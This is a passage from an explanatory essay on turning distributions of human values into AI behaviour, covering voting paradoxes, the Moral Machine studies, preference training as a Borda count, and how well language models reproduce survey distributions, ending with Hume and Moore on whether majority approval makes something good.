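That extra information can also solve the problem of split categories, in which dividing care into two value types made freedom the most common value. Conitzer and colleagues describe the same effect with restaurants. Suppose 52% of a group prefer the Chinese restaurant to the Indian one. If its two floors are listed as separate options, each may get 26% of the vote, and the Indian restaurant would win with 48%. Instant runoff avoids this by removing one floor and passing its votes to the other. Social choice theorists call near-identical options clones,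 and a rule is independent of clones if adding a clone can't change whether an unrelated option wins. Instant runoff and ranked pairs have this property, but the Borda count doesn't.

### Majorities that contradict each other

Taking a majority vote on each question separately can produce answers that contradict each other. Suppose three judges hear a contract case. Under the law, the defendant must pay if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

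| | Valid contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Must the defendant pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions for payment and rejects payment. This is called the discursive dilemma. In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that it extends beyond simple majority voting. Roughly, no rule that treats all people alike and all questions alike can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements whenever each person's judgements are consistent.

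The court can vote on the two conditions and accept what follows, but then the defendant pays although two of the three judges disagree. If it votes only on the verdict, the defendant doesn't pay, but the court has no agreed reason for its decision. AI developers face a similar choice. An AI that follows principles with majority support may reach conclusions that most people reject. If it learns instead from people's verdicts on particular answers, it may have no principle that a majority would accept.

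Even when the questions are unrelated, majority voting can leave most people outvoted on most of them. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described this paradox in 1976, and it can occur with only five voters and three questions.

| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Issues won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| Voter 2 | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| Voter 3 | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| Voter 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
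| Voter 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Result | Yes, 3–2 | Yes, 3–2 | Yes, 3–2 | |

Yes wins every issue, but three of the five voters lose on two of the three issues. If voters cared equally about each issue and had to choose between "yes to everything" and "no to everything", they would choose no by 3 to 2.

Issue-by-issue voting produces the most individual wins, nine out of 15. Answering yes, yes and no would produce only eight, but four of the five voters would then win on most issues, while voter 3 would lose on all three. So a designer who wants to satisfy most people on most issues may have to accept fewer wins in total and a worse result for somebody.

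Separate plots of each question can't reveal the paradox, because each of the three would show 60% for yes. They would look the same if three voters said yes to everything and two said no to everything, and then three of the five would win every time. However, the paradox can't arise if winning sides average at least 75% of the vote. It requires more than half the voters to lose on more than half the issues, which puts more than a quarter of all votes on losing sides. An AI can therefore use single-question majorities more safely for widely shared values than for contested ones.

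### The Moral Machine

The best-known attempt to turn a distribution of moral judgements into a decision rule concerned self-driving cars and is now mainly of historical interest. It began with a website called the Moral Machine, where users saw a car with failed brakes and chose whether it should swerve or stay on course, knowing who would die in each case. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories.

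The researchers estimated how much each factor changed a character's chance of being spared, averaging over all the others. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters' chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher than old characters'. The preferences for women over men and executives over homeless people were weaker. The researchers didn't suggest that governments should adopt these results. A German ethics commission had proposed banning any distinction by personal features such as age, and the researchers argued that policymakers who followed it should expect to explain themselves when a car killed a child.

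Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, turned data from the site into a working procedure. They used 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 people and worked in four steps:

1. Collect each person's choices between pairs of outcomes.
2. Fit a model of each person's preferences, so that the system can predict their view of outcomes they never saw.
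3. Combine the individual models into one model of society.
4. When a car faces a dilemma, use the model to predict how people would rank the available outcomes, and apply a voting rule.

The system was a last resort for cases where the car had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law didn't settle it. Noothigattu and colleagues also proved that, under their model of society, the choice of voting rule hardly matters. The outcome with the highest typical score is an acceptable winner under any rule that treats voters alike, treats outcomes alike and never penalises an outcome for gaining support. Such rules include the Borda count and plurality, which picks the outcome ranked first by the most voters.

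The theorem is correct, but it depends heavily on the third step. The combined model gives each outcome one typical score for the whole society and treats people's differences as random variation of the same size around that score. In such a model, if most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, then most must prefer A to C, so it cannot represent the 23 people whose majority preferences formed a cycle. The voting rules give the same result because the model has already removed the kind of disagreement that makes their results differ. Much of the aggregation therefore happens before the vote.

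A more damaging problem was that the website made people choose which group the car should kill. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how developers should program self-driving cars. Some had to make the same kind of choice, while others could also choose to treat both groups equally. When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was available. In a further study, 89.9% preferred a car programmed to use only factors like the number of lives over one that also used age, sex and status.

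Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that Bigman and Gray's wording favoured equality, because the word "kill" appeared in every option except equal treatment. When Bigman and Gray used more neutral wording in a follow-up, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. It was still high for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

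Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 users who set sliders to show how much each factor should matter, with equal treatment in the middle. Equal treatment was the most common setting for sex, fitness and social status, but not for age, number of lives, or whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The sliders started at positions estimated from each user's earlier choices, which may have influenced the answers, but the pattern was the same among users who moved the sliders.

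The two teams therefore agree that most people don't want cars to take sex or status into account, but they disagree about age. On status, users' slider answers contradict their own choices in the crash scenarios. A voting system built on those choices could have favoured executives over homeless people against the public's wishes. No aggregation rule could have corrected this, because a rule can only select from the options it is given.

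Later work on the system was mostly theoretical. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) showed that many familiar voting rules also perform well under other definitions of when one outcome dominates another, including majority preference. It also warned that such a system should give people no advantage from lying or voting several times, both of which are serious concerns for data from a public website.

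### Training on comparisons is already a vote

Research on aggregation in AI has since turned to language models, where the voting is easier to miss. Reinforcement learning from human feedback fits one score to many people's comparisons of a model's answers. The chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B usually comes from the Boltzmann model, with β set to 1 and a shared score r in place of one person's utility:

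P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved what happens when people really disagree: the scores rank the answers by Borda count.

The proof is short. Define an answer's win rate as the share of comparisons it wins against other answers, averaged over the population. This is the Borda count in a different unit. When the scores fit the data as well as possible, each answer's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate. An answer's predicted win rate goes up whenever its score goes up, so the answer with the higher win rate must also have the higher score. (This assumes plenty of data and a model free to give each answer any score.)

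The Borda count can be a poor choice when strong preferences are concentrated in a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on university admissions. Most users are from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. To add some numbers, suppose 20% of users gain 10 points each from the information and the other 80% lose one point each. Including it adds 1.2 points per user on average, but the answer without it wins 80% of the comparisons, so the model is trained to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving more weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous in other cases.

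The Borda count's weakness with clones also matters more for language models than for elections. Suppose the forum's 100 members compare levels of strictness, and each prefers the level closer to their own. If the only options are 2 and 8, 2 wins by 55 to 45. A developer then adds 9, which every member likes less than 8.

| Level | Win rate against 2 | Against 8 | Against 9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
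| 2 | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 8 | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| 9 | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

Now 8 has the highest score, although nobody has changed their mind and a majority still prefers 2. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models naturally generate many near-copies of the same answer, so the scores can depend on how often each kind of answer happened to come up. They describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others. It works, but someone has to define when two answers count as similar.

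Small technical choices can also change the rule. Many developers replace people's split votes on each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the scores. Halpern and colleagues note that this turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which counts how many one-to-one contests each option wins. In the table, 2 wins both of its contests and 8 wins only one, so this step would make 2 the winner again.

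Real systems may do worse than either rule. A practical score has to generalise to answers nobody has compared, so the developer can't set each answer's score separately. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, under this restriction, the fitted score can rank one answer above another that everyone prefers, which no standard voting rule would do.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest keeping a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tested this on a dataset in which some annotators had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. On prompts that trick models into giving harmful answers, a score model trained in the normal way on the mixed data preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. When they instead ranked answers by the bottom 1% of each distribution, so that an answer needed to be acceptable even at its lowest scores,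 the rate fell to 13.4%. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The annotators disagreed because they had different instructions, not different values, but the same method could protect minorities. However, it nearly gives a veto to whoever objects most.

### How much the vote can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility can be lost by learning from comparisons. It assumes that each person gets a utility between 0 and 1 from each answer. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while a distortion of 3 means that, in the worst case, people could have been three times better off on average.

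The results depend on β, which again measures how reliably people pick the answer they value more. If β is 5, someone who gets utility 1 from one answer and 0 from another picks the first 99.3% of the time. If the first answer's utility is only 0.1, they pick it 62.2% of the time. So a preference ten times as strong moves the rate only about four times as far from 50%.

This compression can hide the best answer completely. Suppose 20% of people get utility 1 from answer A and nothing from any other, while 80% get 0.1 from every other answer and nothing from A. With β at 5, every comparison comes out almost exactly even. The average utility of A is 0.20 and that of every other answer is 0.08, but the comparisons give no clue that A is different. Collecting more of them wouldn't help. Gölz and colleagues used a construction like this to prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no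 method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e⁻ᵝ)/(1 − e⁻ᵝ)

For β = 5 this is about 2.5, and for larger values it is close to β/2.

| Method | No limit on how far training changes the model | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible, one comparison per person | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Standard training on human feedback | At least about β, at most in proportion to β² | Can grow exponentially with β |

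The right-hand column is closer to practice, because developers usually limit how far training moves a model from its starting point. The exponential result arises when the answers people compared most often are ones the starting model rarely gives. The scores then fit those common comparisons well and the rare ones badly, but the model has to choose between answers that people rarely compared. Gölz and colleagues found no upper limit on the distortion, whatever the value of β, when the choice of which answers to compare is uneven in certain ways.

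Nash learning from human feedback avoids this by not using scores. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a head-to-head vote. For the 23 people with circular majorities, the mixture is B about 64% of the time, A 27% and C 9%. But when one option beats every other, the mixture contains only that option. In the forum it would always choose 2, which does nothing for the 45 people who want order, even though this method has the best guarantee for average utility.

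These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues don't estimate how much utility real chatbots lose. Their calculation also assumes that one person's utility can be compared with another's. Still, the result is a good reason to collect better data as well as improve the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify which sets of preferences exist in a population and how common each one is.

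### Does aggregation avoid moral judgement?

*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) agrees with Seth Baum that developers can't stay out of ethics by holding a vote. It argues that voting only moves the moral judgement somewhere less visible.

Their main example is an AI that has to decide whether to remove "Napalm Girl", a famous photograph of a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War. Removing it respects a norm against showing naked children. Leaving it up preserves a historical record and keeps a public-domain image available. If the AI counts the considerations in favour of each option, leaving the photograph up wins by two to one. If one consideration against an option is enough to forbid it, both options are forbidden. A developer who can't decide how to weigh these considerations could let the public vote instead, but would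 then face Seth Baum's three decisions about standing, measurement and aggregation again. Each could change the outcome as much as the original weighing did.

Baum and Slavkovik also argue that some decisions shouldn't go to a vote. They draw on the economist Amartya Sen, who proposed in 1970 that each person should have the final say over certain matters. Someone who objects to nudity may want their own phone to block nude images, and the global average opinion of nudity seems irrelevant to that choice.

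Conitzer and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that deliberate use of social choice would make AI systems fairer by including more people, and would make them more widely accepted. It might also give more accurate answers to factual questions, an idea that goes back to the Condorcet jury theorem. They accept that careless aggregation can produce circular or contradictory results, but reply that social choice theorists study how to prevent them.

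Baum and Slavkovik's view is largely compatible with this one, although they present it as opposed. Conitzer and colleagues leave open who should give feedback, in what form and under which rule, and say these questions need careful thought. Baum and Slavkovik want designers to state their assumptions and let others challenge them, and they don't reject voting. The results on preference training support both sides. Developers who pool human comparisons are already holding a vote, so they can't avoid having a rule and would do better to choose one for reasons they can defend. Having people deliberate before they vote might reduce the disagreement, but developers would still need a rule for any that remained.

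The rule involves more moral judgement in some cases than in others. If 95 forum members wanted 2 and five wanted 8, the median would be 2, the mean would be 2.3 and a random draw would give 2 in 95% of cases, so the choice of rule would matter fairly little. With a 55–45 split, the choice of rule determines who gets their way, so designers have much more to justify.

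## How well do language models reproduce measured distributions?

A designer who has measured a distribution of values and chosen a rule for using it still has to get the distribution into the AI. Language models may already contain much of it, since they learn from an enormous amount of text in which people argue about what matters. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* proposes a testable measure called distributional alignment, which is how closely a model's probability of giving each answer to any given question matches the share of a group who give that answer. If 70% of the group say yes, a model that matches them says yes about 70% of the time, as if each reply came from a group member drawn at random.

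The definition only works where someone has chosen a population and measured its answers. The *Roadmap* asks whose distribution a general system like ChatGPT should match, and notes that many open-ended questions have no frequency data. Nearly all the tests therefore use multiple-choice survey questions.

### Scoring the match

Researchers can get a distribution from a model in three ways. They can read the probability it assigns to each answer letter, ask the same question many times and count the replies, or ask it to state what percentage of people would choose each option. They then measure how far this distribution is from the survey's.

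Let P(k) be the share of people who choose option k, and Q(k) the model's share. The total variation distance is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|

This is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. It treats every wrong answer alike, so "agree" is as far from "strongly agree" as "strongly disagree" is. The Wasserstein distance also counts how far along the scale the answers would have to move:

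W(P, Q) = Σ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|

Here F_P(k) is the share of people who chose option k or an earlier one, F_Q(k) is the model's corresponding share, and the sum runs over every option except the last. With N options, the distance is at most N − 1, so researchers often report an alignment score of 1 − W/(N − 1), where 1 is a perfect match.

Suppose people answer a four-option question as in the first row of this table, and four models try to match them.

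| | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree | TV | W | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | – | – | – |
| Model A | 20% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Model B | 20% | 30% | 20% | 30% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Equal shares | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Always "agree" | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

For model B, the running totals are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, against 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 for people. The three gaps of 0.2 add up to 0.6, so the score is 1 − 0.6/3 = 0.80. Models A and B have the same total variation distance, but in B's distribution a fifth of the population has shifted from one end of the scale to the other.

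The last two rows show that a score in the 0.8s can mean very little. A model that ignores the population and picks options evenly scores 0.83 here, and one that always gives the same answer scores 0.73.

The result can also depend on the choice of measure. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) simulated responses to security surveys and found that models looked very similar to people on Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure that ignores the order of the options. Most models matched people much less closely on a chi-squared measure.

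### Preference training narrows the answers

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA, a test of about 1,500 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, and found that models resembled the public less after alignment training than before it. Later that year, Durmus and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA, which covers many countries. The models they tested put most of their probability on a few options, while people's answers were more spread out.

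The *Roadmap* repeated the comparison with models that are now old. After alignment training, the Jensen–Shannon distance between Llama 2's answers and those of Americans rose from 0.43 to 0.56 for the smaller version and from 0.37 to 0.53 for the larger one. For GPT-3 it hardly changed (0.40 to 0.42). The only exception was a personality questionnaire, on which GPT-3 moved closer to people after alignment training. OpenAI had by then replaced the original versions of GPT-3, so its before-and-after comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training.

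The *Roadmap* suggests a reason for the pattern. In its first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Suppose 70% of writers answer a question with A and 30% with B, and the model gives A with probability q. Its average penalty is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

which is smallest when q = 0.7, so the training rewards answering in proportion. Preference training has no such property. It rewards answers with high scores, and if A scores even slightly higher than B, the model does best by always giving A. The usual limit on how far this training can move a model weakens the effect but doesn't reverse it.

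*Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) found the same trade-off in more recent systems. Models that have had only the first stage of training match distributions better, but they follow instructions badly, so few people would want to use them.

### What a model can state and what it answers

A model may be able to describe a distribution of answers that its own answers don't match. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) tested this in *Speak vs. Know* by asking models about the World Values Survey in two ways. In the first, the model wrote the percentage of a country's people who would choose each option. In the second, it answered as a typical respondent from that country, and the researchers recorded the probability it assigned to each answer letter.

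| Model | Score of stated distribution | Score of answered distribution | Questions with the same top answer in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.875 | 0.765 | 64.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.865 | 0.804 | 62.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.843 | 0.779 | 60.5% |

The stated distributions fit better for all three models, and on 37% of questions the option a model called most popular was not the one it was most likely to choose. These models are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026, so the gap may be different now.

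The advantage of the stated distributions was mostly in their shape, since both methods' top answers were about equally close to those of real respondents. The measure of spread runs from 0 (everyone gives one answer) to 1 (all options are equally common). Real respondents scored 0.77, the stated distributions 0.83 to 0.87, and the distributions of model answers only 0.17 to 0.51. That last spread falls to 0 if a developer sets a model to always give its most probable answer.

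Flat distributions can produce strange matches. When Liu and colleagues asked OLMo for percentages without naming a country, its second-best match among 66 countries and regions was Mongolia, although it had been trained on almost no Mongolian text. OLMo's answers were spread nearly evenly over the options, like the "equal shares" row of the table above, and Mongolians' answers happen to be too.

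Liu and colleagues' remedy is to average the two distributions, with a weight that usually keeps the model's own top answer first. Across six models and three sets of questions, this raised agreement on the top answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, but it also raised the total variation distance from people's answers from 28.8% to 33.8%. The average describes the model more fairly, but calculating it doesn't change the model's answers. Even the stated distributions, at 28.8%, are far from the surveys, since more than a quarter of their answers would have to move to match.

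*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker et al., 2026) compared three ways of putting 101 World Values Survey questions to four models. The prompts told the model that its user came from a certain country, asked it to answer as a person from that country, or asked it to predict how such a person would answer. Prediction matched the survey best for three of the models, while role-play and prediction did equally well for the fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4's average distance from the survey was about 0.34 when it answered in English with no mention of a country, 0.31 when it played a person from the country and 0.27 when it predicted that person's answers.

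Each model gave only one answer per question and wording, which can't match a spread of answers, so none of these distances could have reached zero. The study is better evidence about where a model places a country's opinion than about whether it reproduces the disagreement within that country. The improvements were largest on religion, gender roles and work. Questions about democracy and trust in institutions stayed difficult, perhaps because national stereotypes are less helpful for answering them.

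### Religion in Asia

Averages over many questions can hide subjects on which a model does badly. In *Mind the Gap*, Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026) compared models with Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories. GPT-4o-mini had an alignment score of 95.2% on questions that didn't mention religion and 90.2% on questions that did. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 94.6% and 89.9%. Both models were about twice as far from a perfect score on the questions that mentioned religion.

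Shankar and colleagues conclude that models consistently fail to represent religious views, which is a stronger claim than their numbers support. In a finer breakdown, GPT-4o-mini did worse on questions about demographics (88.8%) than on religion, and Gemini did slightly worse on a mixed group of other questions (89.5%) than on religion. On the two measures that ignore the order of the options, GPT-4o-mini scored within a hundredth of the same on religious questions as on the rest, and Gemini did slightly better on the religious ones.

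Their evidence about minorities is more worrying. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini chose the more plausible of two scenarios about members of Indian religious groups. It tended to choose negative scenarios over positive ones for Shia and Sunni Muslims, Jains and Parsis, but positive ones for Hindus and Sikhs. Such a pattern would barely affect a national average, because most of these groups are small.

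Asking in the local language helped somewhat. The largest gain was for Gemma 3 on religious questions in Sri Lanka, where switching from English to Sinhala cut the Jensen–Shannon measure from 0.47 to 0.32. A second measure, Hellinger distance, fell only from 0.49 to 0.47.

### Right about people, wrong about the population

A model can get better at predicting individuals while its distribution gets worse. Suppose 50 of 100 people say yes. One model predicts 50 yeses but assigns them at random, so it is right about roughly 50 people, and its distribution matches the real one exactly. Another predicts yes for all 50 people who said yes and for 30 who said no. It is right about 70 people, but it predicts 80% yes when the real figure is 50%.

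In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) gave three models the age, sex, education, income, religion and party of 340 Americans and asked them to predict each person's answers to two questions about vaccines. Rewriting the prompt as a formal survey record raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement with people's answers about federal oversight of vaccine safety by 0.046, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but moved the distribution of its answers 0.036 further from the real one. The same change brought the distributions from GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash closer to the real one.

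This is a small effect in one model on one question. Of the 17 clear changes in distribution that Huang and Lee measured, 15 were improvements. Part of Claude's gain is also doubtful, because their measure of agreement can rise when predictions become more spread out, and Claude's squared error went up slightly. It is still worth checking both levels for each model.

The models' starting errors were much larger than any change the prompts made. Among respondents, 70% agreed that vaccines are safe, 26% neither agreed nor disagreed, and 4% disagreed.

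| Predictor | Neither agree nor disagree | Wasserstein distance from people |
|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical model | – | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 0.67 |

GPT-5.4-mini predicted that everyone would agree, while Claude predicted that 34% would disagree. A standard regression, given the same six facts about each person and trained on other respondents' answers, came much closer than any of the language models. Huang and Lee suggest that many people choose the middle option because they have no opinion, but models infer a position from each profile anyway. If so, an AI that relied on simulated people would overestimate how opinionated the public is.

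Giving a model more information about each person improves its estimate of the overall distribution of answers more than its predictions of individual answers. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built simulated versions of members of a Dutch survey panel from their earlier answers, then tested them on later ones. On regularly repeated questions, a model with no personal information matched 47.8% of answers, and the best simulation matched 53.6%. The distance between the simulated and real distributions improved far more, falling from 0.53 to about 0.30.

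Jia and colleagues also clustered the real people by their answers and did the same with the simulated people. In 11 of 12 set-ups, the two sets of clusters agreed no better, or barely better, than chance. This fits what Williams and colleagues found, that a model can match people's answers to single questions but lose the relationships between them.

### Attempts to install a distribution

Developers can try to train a model to answer in the right proportions. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a very small model, Llama-3.2 1B, on the proportions of Americans who chose each answer in OpinionQA. On questions left out of the training data, the fine-tuned model's average Wasserstein distance from the public's answers was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the original model.

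That is a solid improvement, but a simpler method achieved more than half of it. Flattening all of the original model's answer distributions by the same fixed amount reduced the distance to 0.17. Much of the problem was therefore that the model put too much probability on its most likely answers, which a developer can fix without training it on Americans' opinions.

Training on one topic nearly always helped with others. The gains were largest between related topics, such as from politics to trust in institutions. This is some of the best evidence that a developer wouldn't need to survey people on every topic.

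Jo then tried open-ended questions from the game show *Family Feud*, for which the model had to produce the answers itself. 100 people had answered each question. When asked to name something people read besides books, for example, 49 said magazines and 43 said newspapers. Training reduced the total variation distance by only 0.07, to 0.67, and for about 20% of new questions the model still produced no answer that any of the 100 people had given.

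Both kinds of training had side effects. Training on OpinionQA lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test, while training on *Family Feud* raised it but left the model telling jokes without punchlines and breaking off about a third of its stories. A model this small may be unusually fragile, so larger ones might not have these problems. Sorensen's Spectrum Tuning, which trains models on more than 40 datasets that call for varied answers, improved both instruction-following and several kinds of diversity.

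Improving a model's fit to one group can also worsen its fit to another. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) gave three models profiles of people from China, Slovakia and the United States and asked how important God is in each person's life, on a scale from 1 to 10. Among American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, 37% chose 10, but Bielik, a Polish model, answered 5 for them 90% of the time.

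Czolgowski and Iyasele then fine-tuned Bielik on other survey answers from the five groups it fitted worst. Its distance fell by 16.8%, and the fit improved for all five groups. The worst-fitting groups had been American, but after the training they were older Chinese people. A plausible explanation is that the training moved the model towards religious answers in general, which would hurt the fit for China, where 52% of people choose 1. An average over all groups would not have shown this change in which groups fitted worst.

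Yehudai and colleagues simulated a population with many copies of a model instead of training one model to vary. They told each copy that it was a person who greatly valued, for example, power or tradition, and mixed the copies in the proportions found among humans. They then gave the simulated population a values questionnaire and compared the correlations among the ten value types with those in human data. The best mixture, in which a model with no assigned value represented the non-classified people, scored 82.8 out of 100 across seven models.

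An equal mixture of the ten values scored 79.4, so getting the frequencies right added little. This makes sense because the test measures which values go together, and a model can learn that from text without knowing how common each value is. The copies' values also predicted their answers about behaviour in a fairly human way, with average correlations between 0.46 and 0.68 depending on the model. However, the behaviour was self-reported in more questionnaires, including one on helping others and one on everyday habits, rather than observed.

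*Utility Engineering* (2025) changed a model's preferences between states of the world. It simulated a citizens' assembly with language models, using profiles drawn from United States census data, and recorded how the simulated citizens split on pairs of outcomes. (The study's outcomes range from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty.) It then trained Llama-3.1-8B to give each answer in the same proportion. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority on new pairs rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political bias visibly decreased.

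Training can change which outcomes a model prefers, and the change carries over to comparisons outside the training data. But the 90.6% measures agreement with the majority. A model that always chose the majority's option would score 100%, even where the assembly split 55–45, so the figure doesn't establish that the model learned the proportions. The citizens were also simulated, and the models in Huang and Lee's study either left out vaccine sceptics or greatly overstated their number. A developer who trained a model on an assembly with errors like those would train it on the errors as well as the values.

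### Answers and conduct

All of these tests require a model to answer questions. An AI that acts for people will often face situations that no survey has covered, such as finding a colleague's private messages during a routine task. Researchers have no measured distribution for those situations, so they can't score what the AI does in the same way, and they don't know whether training on survey answers carries over.

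There is little evidence for that hope. Jo's model did improve on topics outside its training, but those topics came in the same multiple-choice format, and its jokes and stories changed in unintended ways. Liu and colleagues found that a model often failed to apply what it could state about a group when answering the same question, and going from a questionnaire to an action is a much larger step. A more useful test would give a model realistic tasks and compare what it did with what a sample of people say it should have done.

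Even a perfect match might be undesirable. The *Roadmap* objects that a proportional model would often express harmful opinions if they are common. For example, many respondents to the World Values Survey think men make better political leaders than women, and a model that matched them would say so just as often. The *Roadmap* suggests limiting the model to answers that count as reasonable, but its answers would then no longer match the measured distribution. The *Roadmap* also notes that random variation is a bad idea when a developer needs tight control over a model's behaviour.

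The objection applies to a model that adopts the answers as its own. It doesn't apply to one that reports them, because telling a user that most people hold a view isn't the same as asserting it. The stated distribution is therefore the one that matters for describing human values, and a gap between it and the model's own answers may even be welcome.

This also complicates the finding that preference training narrows a model's answers. Some of the lost variety is ordinary disagreement, which a developer might want back, but some is probably cruelty and prejudice that the training was supposed to remove. The distances in this section count the loss of either as an error, so a developer would have to score the two kinds of question separately to learn how much of each the training removed.

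## Does being widely valued make something good?

A developer who wants a model to keep a population's ordinary disagreements but lose its cruelty has to treat some common values as bad. That conflicts with an argument that may be part of the plot's appeal:

1. Most people value X.
2. What most people value is good.
3. So X is good.

If both premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Surveys can support the first premise, that most people value something, but not the second, that what most people value is good. A researcher could ask people whether they agree with the second premise, but their agreement would prove it only if that premise were already true.

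The second premise could mean that majorities are good at detecting what is good, as a thermometer detects heat. Majority opinion would then be evidence of what is good, which is a separate question. The premise could also mean that wide approval itself makes something good, as wide acceptance turns paper into money. This is a claim about what goodness is, and even a majority that was never wrong wouldn't prove it, because the majority might only be detecting goodness accurately.

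### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume noticed that writers on morality move without explanation from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be. He thought they should explain this step, because "ought" introduces something new. Philosophers now usually take this to mean that purely factual premises never entail a moral conclusion. So the fact that 34 people in 100 put care first doesn't entail that anyone, or any AI, ought to do the same.

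Hume's point doesn't refute the three-step argument, because the second premise is meant to connect facts about what people value to a claim about what is good. Every moral theory needs some premise that connects facts to values. Utilitarianism, for example, needs the premise that happiness is good.

The best-known argument from desire to value is in John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1861). Mill argued that just as the only proof that something is visible is that people see it, the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore replied that "visible" means that people can see a thing, but "desirable" means that it deserves to be desired, and people desire plenty of things that don't.

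Mill's defenders point out that he called people's desires evidence of what is desirable, and had already said that ultimate ends can't be proved in the ordinary sense. On their reading, working out what is worth wanting can only start from what people desire. This argument is much better, but it supports only the first meaning of the premise.

Mill also didn't give majorities any special authority. He argued that each person's happiness is a good to that person, so the general happiness is a good to everyone taken together. In a letter of 1868 he explained that he meant only that if A's happiness is a good, and B's, and C's, then their sum must be a good. A minority's misery lowers that sum however many people approve of it.

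### Moore's open question

Moore had a more general argument against defining goodness in other terms. If "good" just meant "valued by most people", the question "Most people value this, but is it good?" would be as pointless as "This is good, but is it good?" But the first question isn't pointless. Someone in 1820 who knew that most of their neighbours accepted child labour could still seriously wonder whether it was good. Moore concluded that goodness can't be the same as being widely valued, or as any other natural property, such as being pleasant.

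The standard reply is that Moore's test only shows a difference in meaning. Before modern chemistry, people could sensibly have asked whether water was H₂O, even though it is. Goodness might likewise turn out to be wide approval, although the word "good" doesn't mean that.

This reply shows that Moore's argument isn't a proof, but it gives no reason to accept the premise. Chemists identified water with H₂O because its composition explained what people already knew about water, such as how it boils and freezes. To make a similar case, a defender of the premise would have to show that wide approval explains what people already believe about goodness, and it explains very little. People call a policy good because it feeds hungry children, or a friend good because she keeps her promises. None of the 34 people who put care first does so because the other 33 agree.

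### The average man

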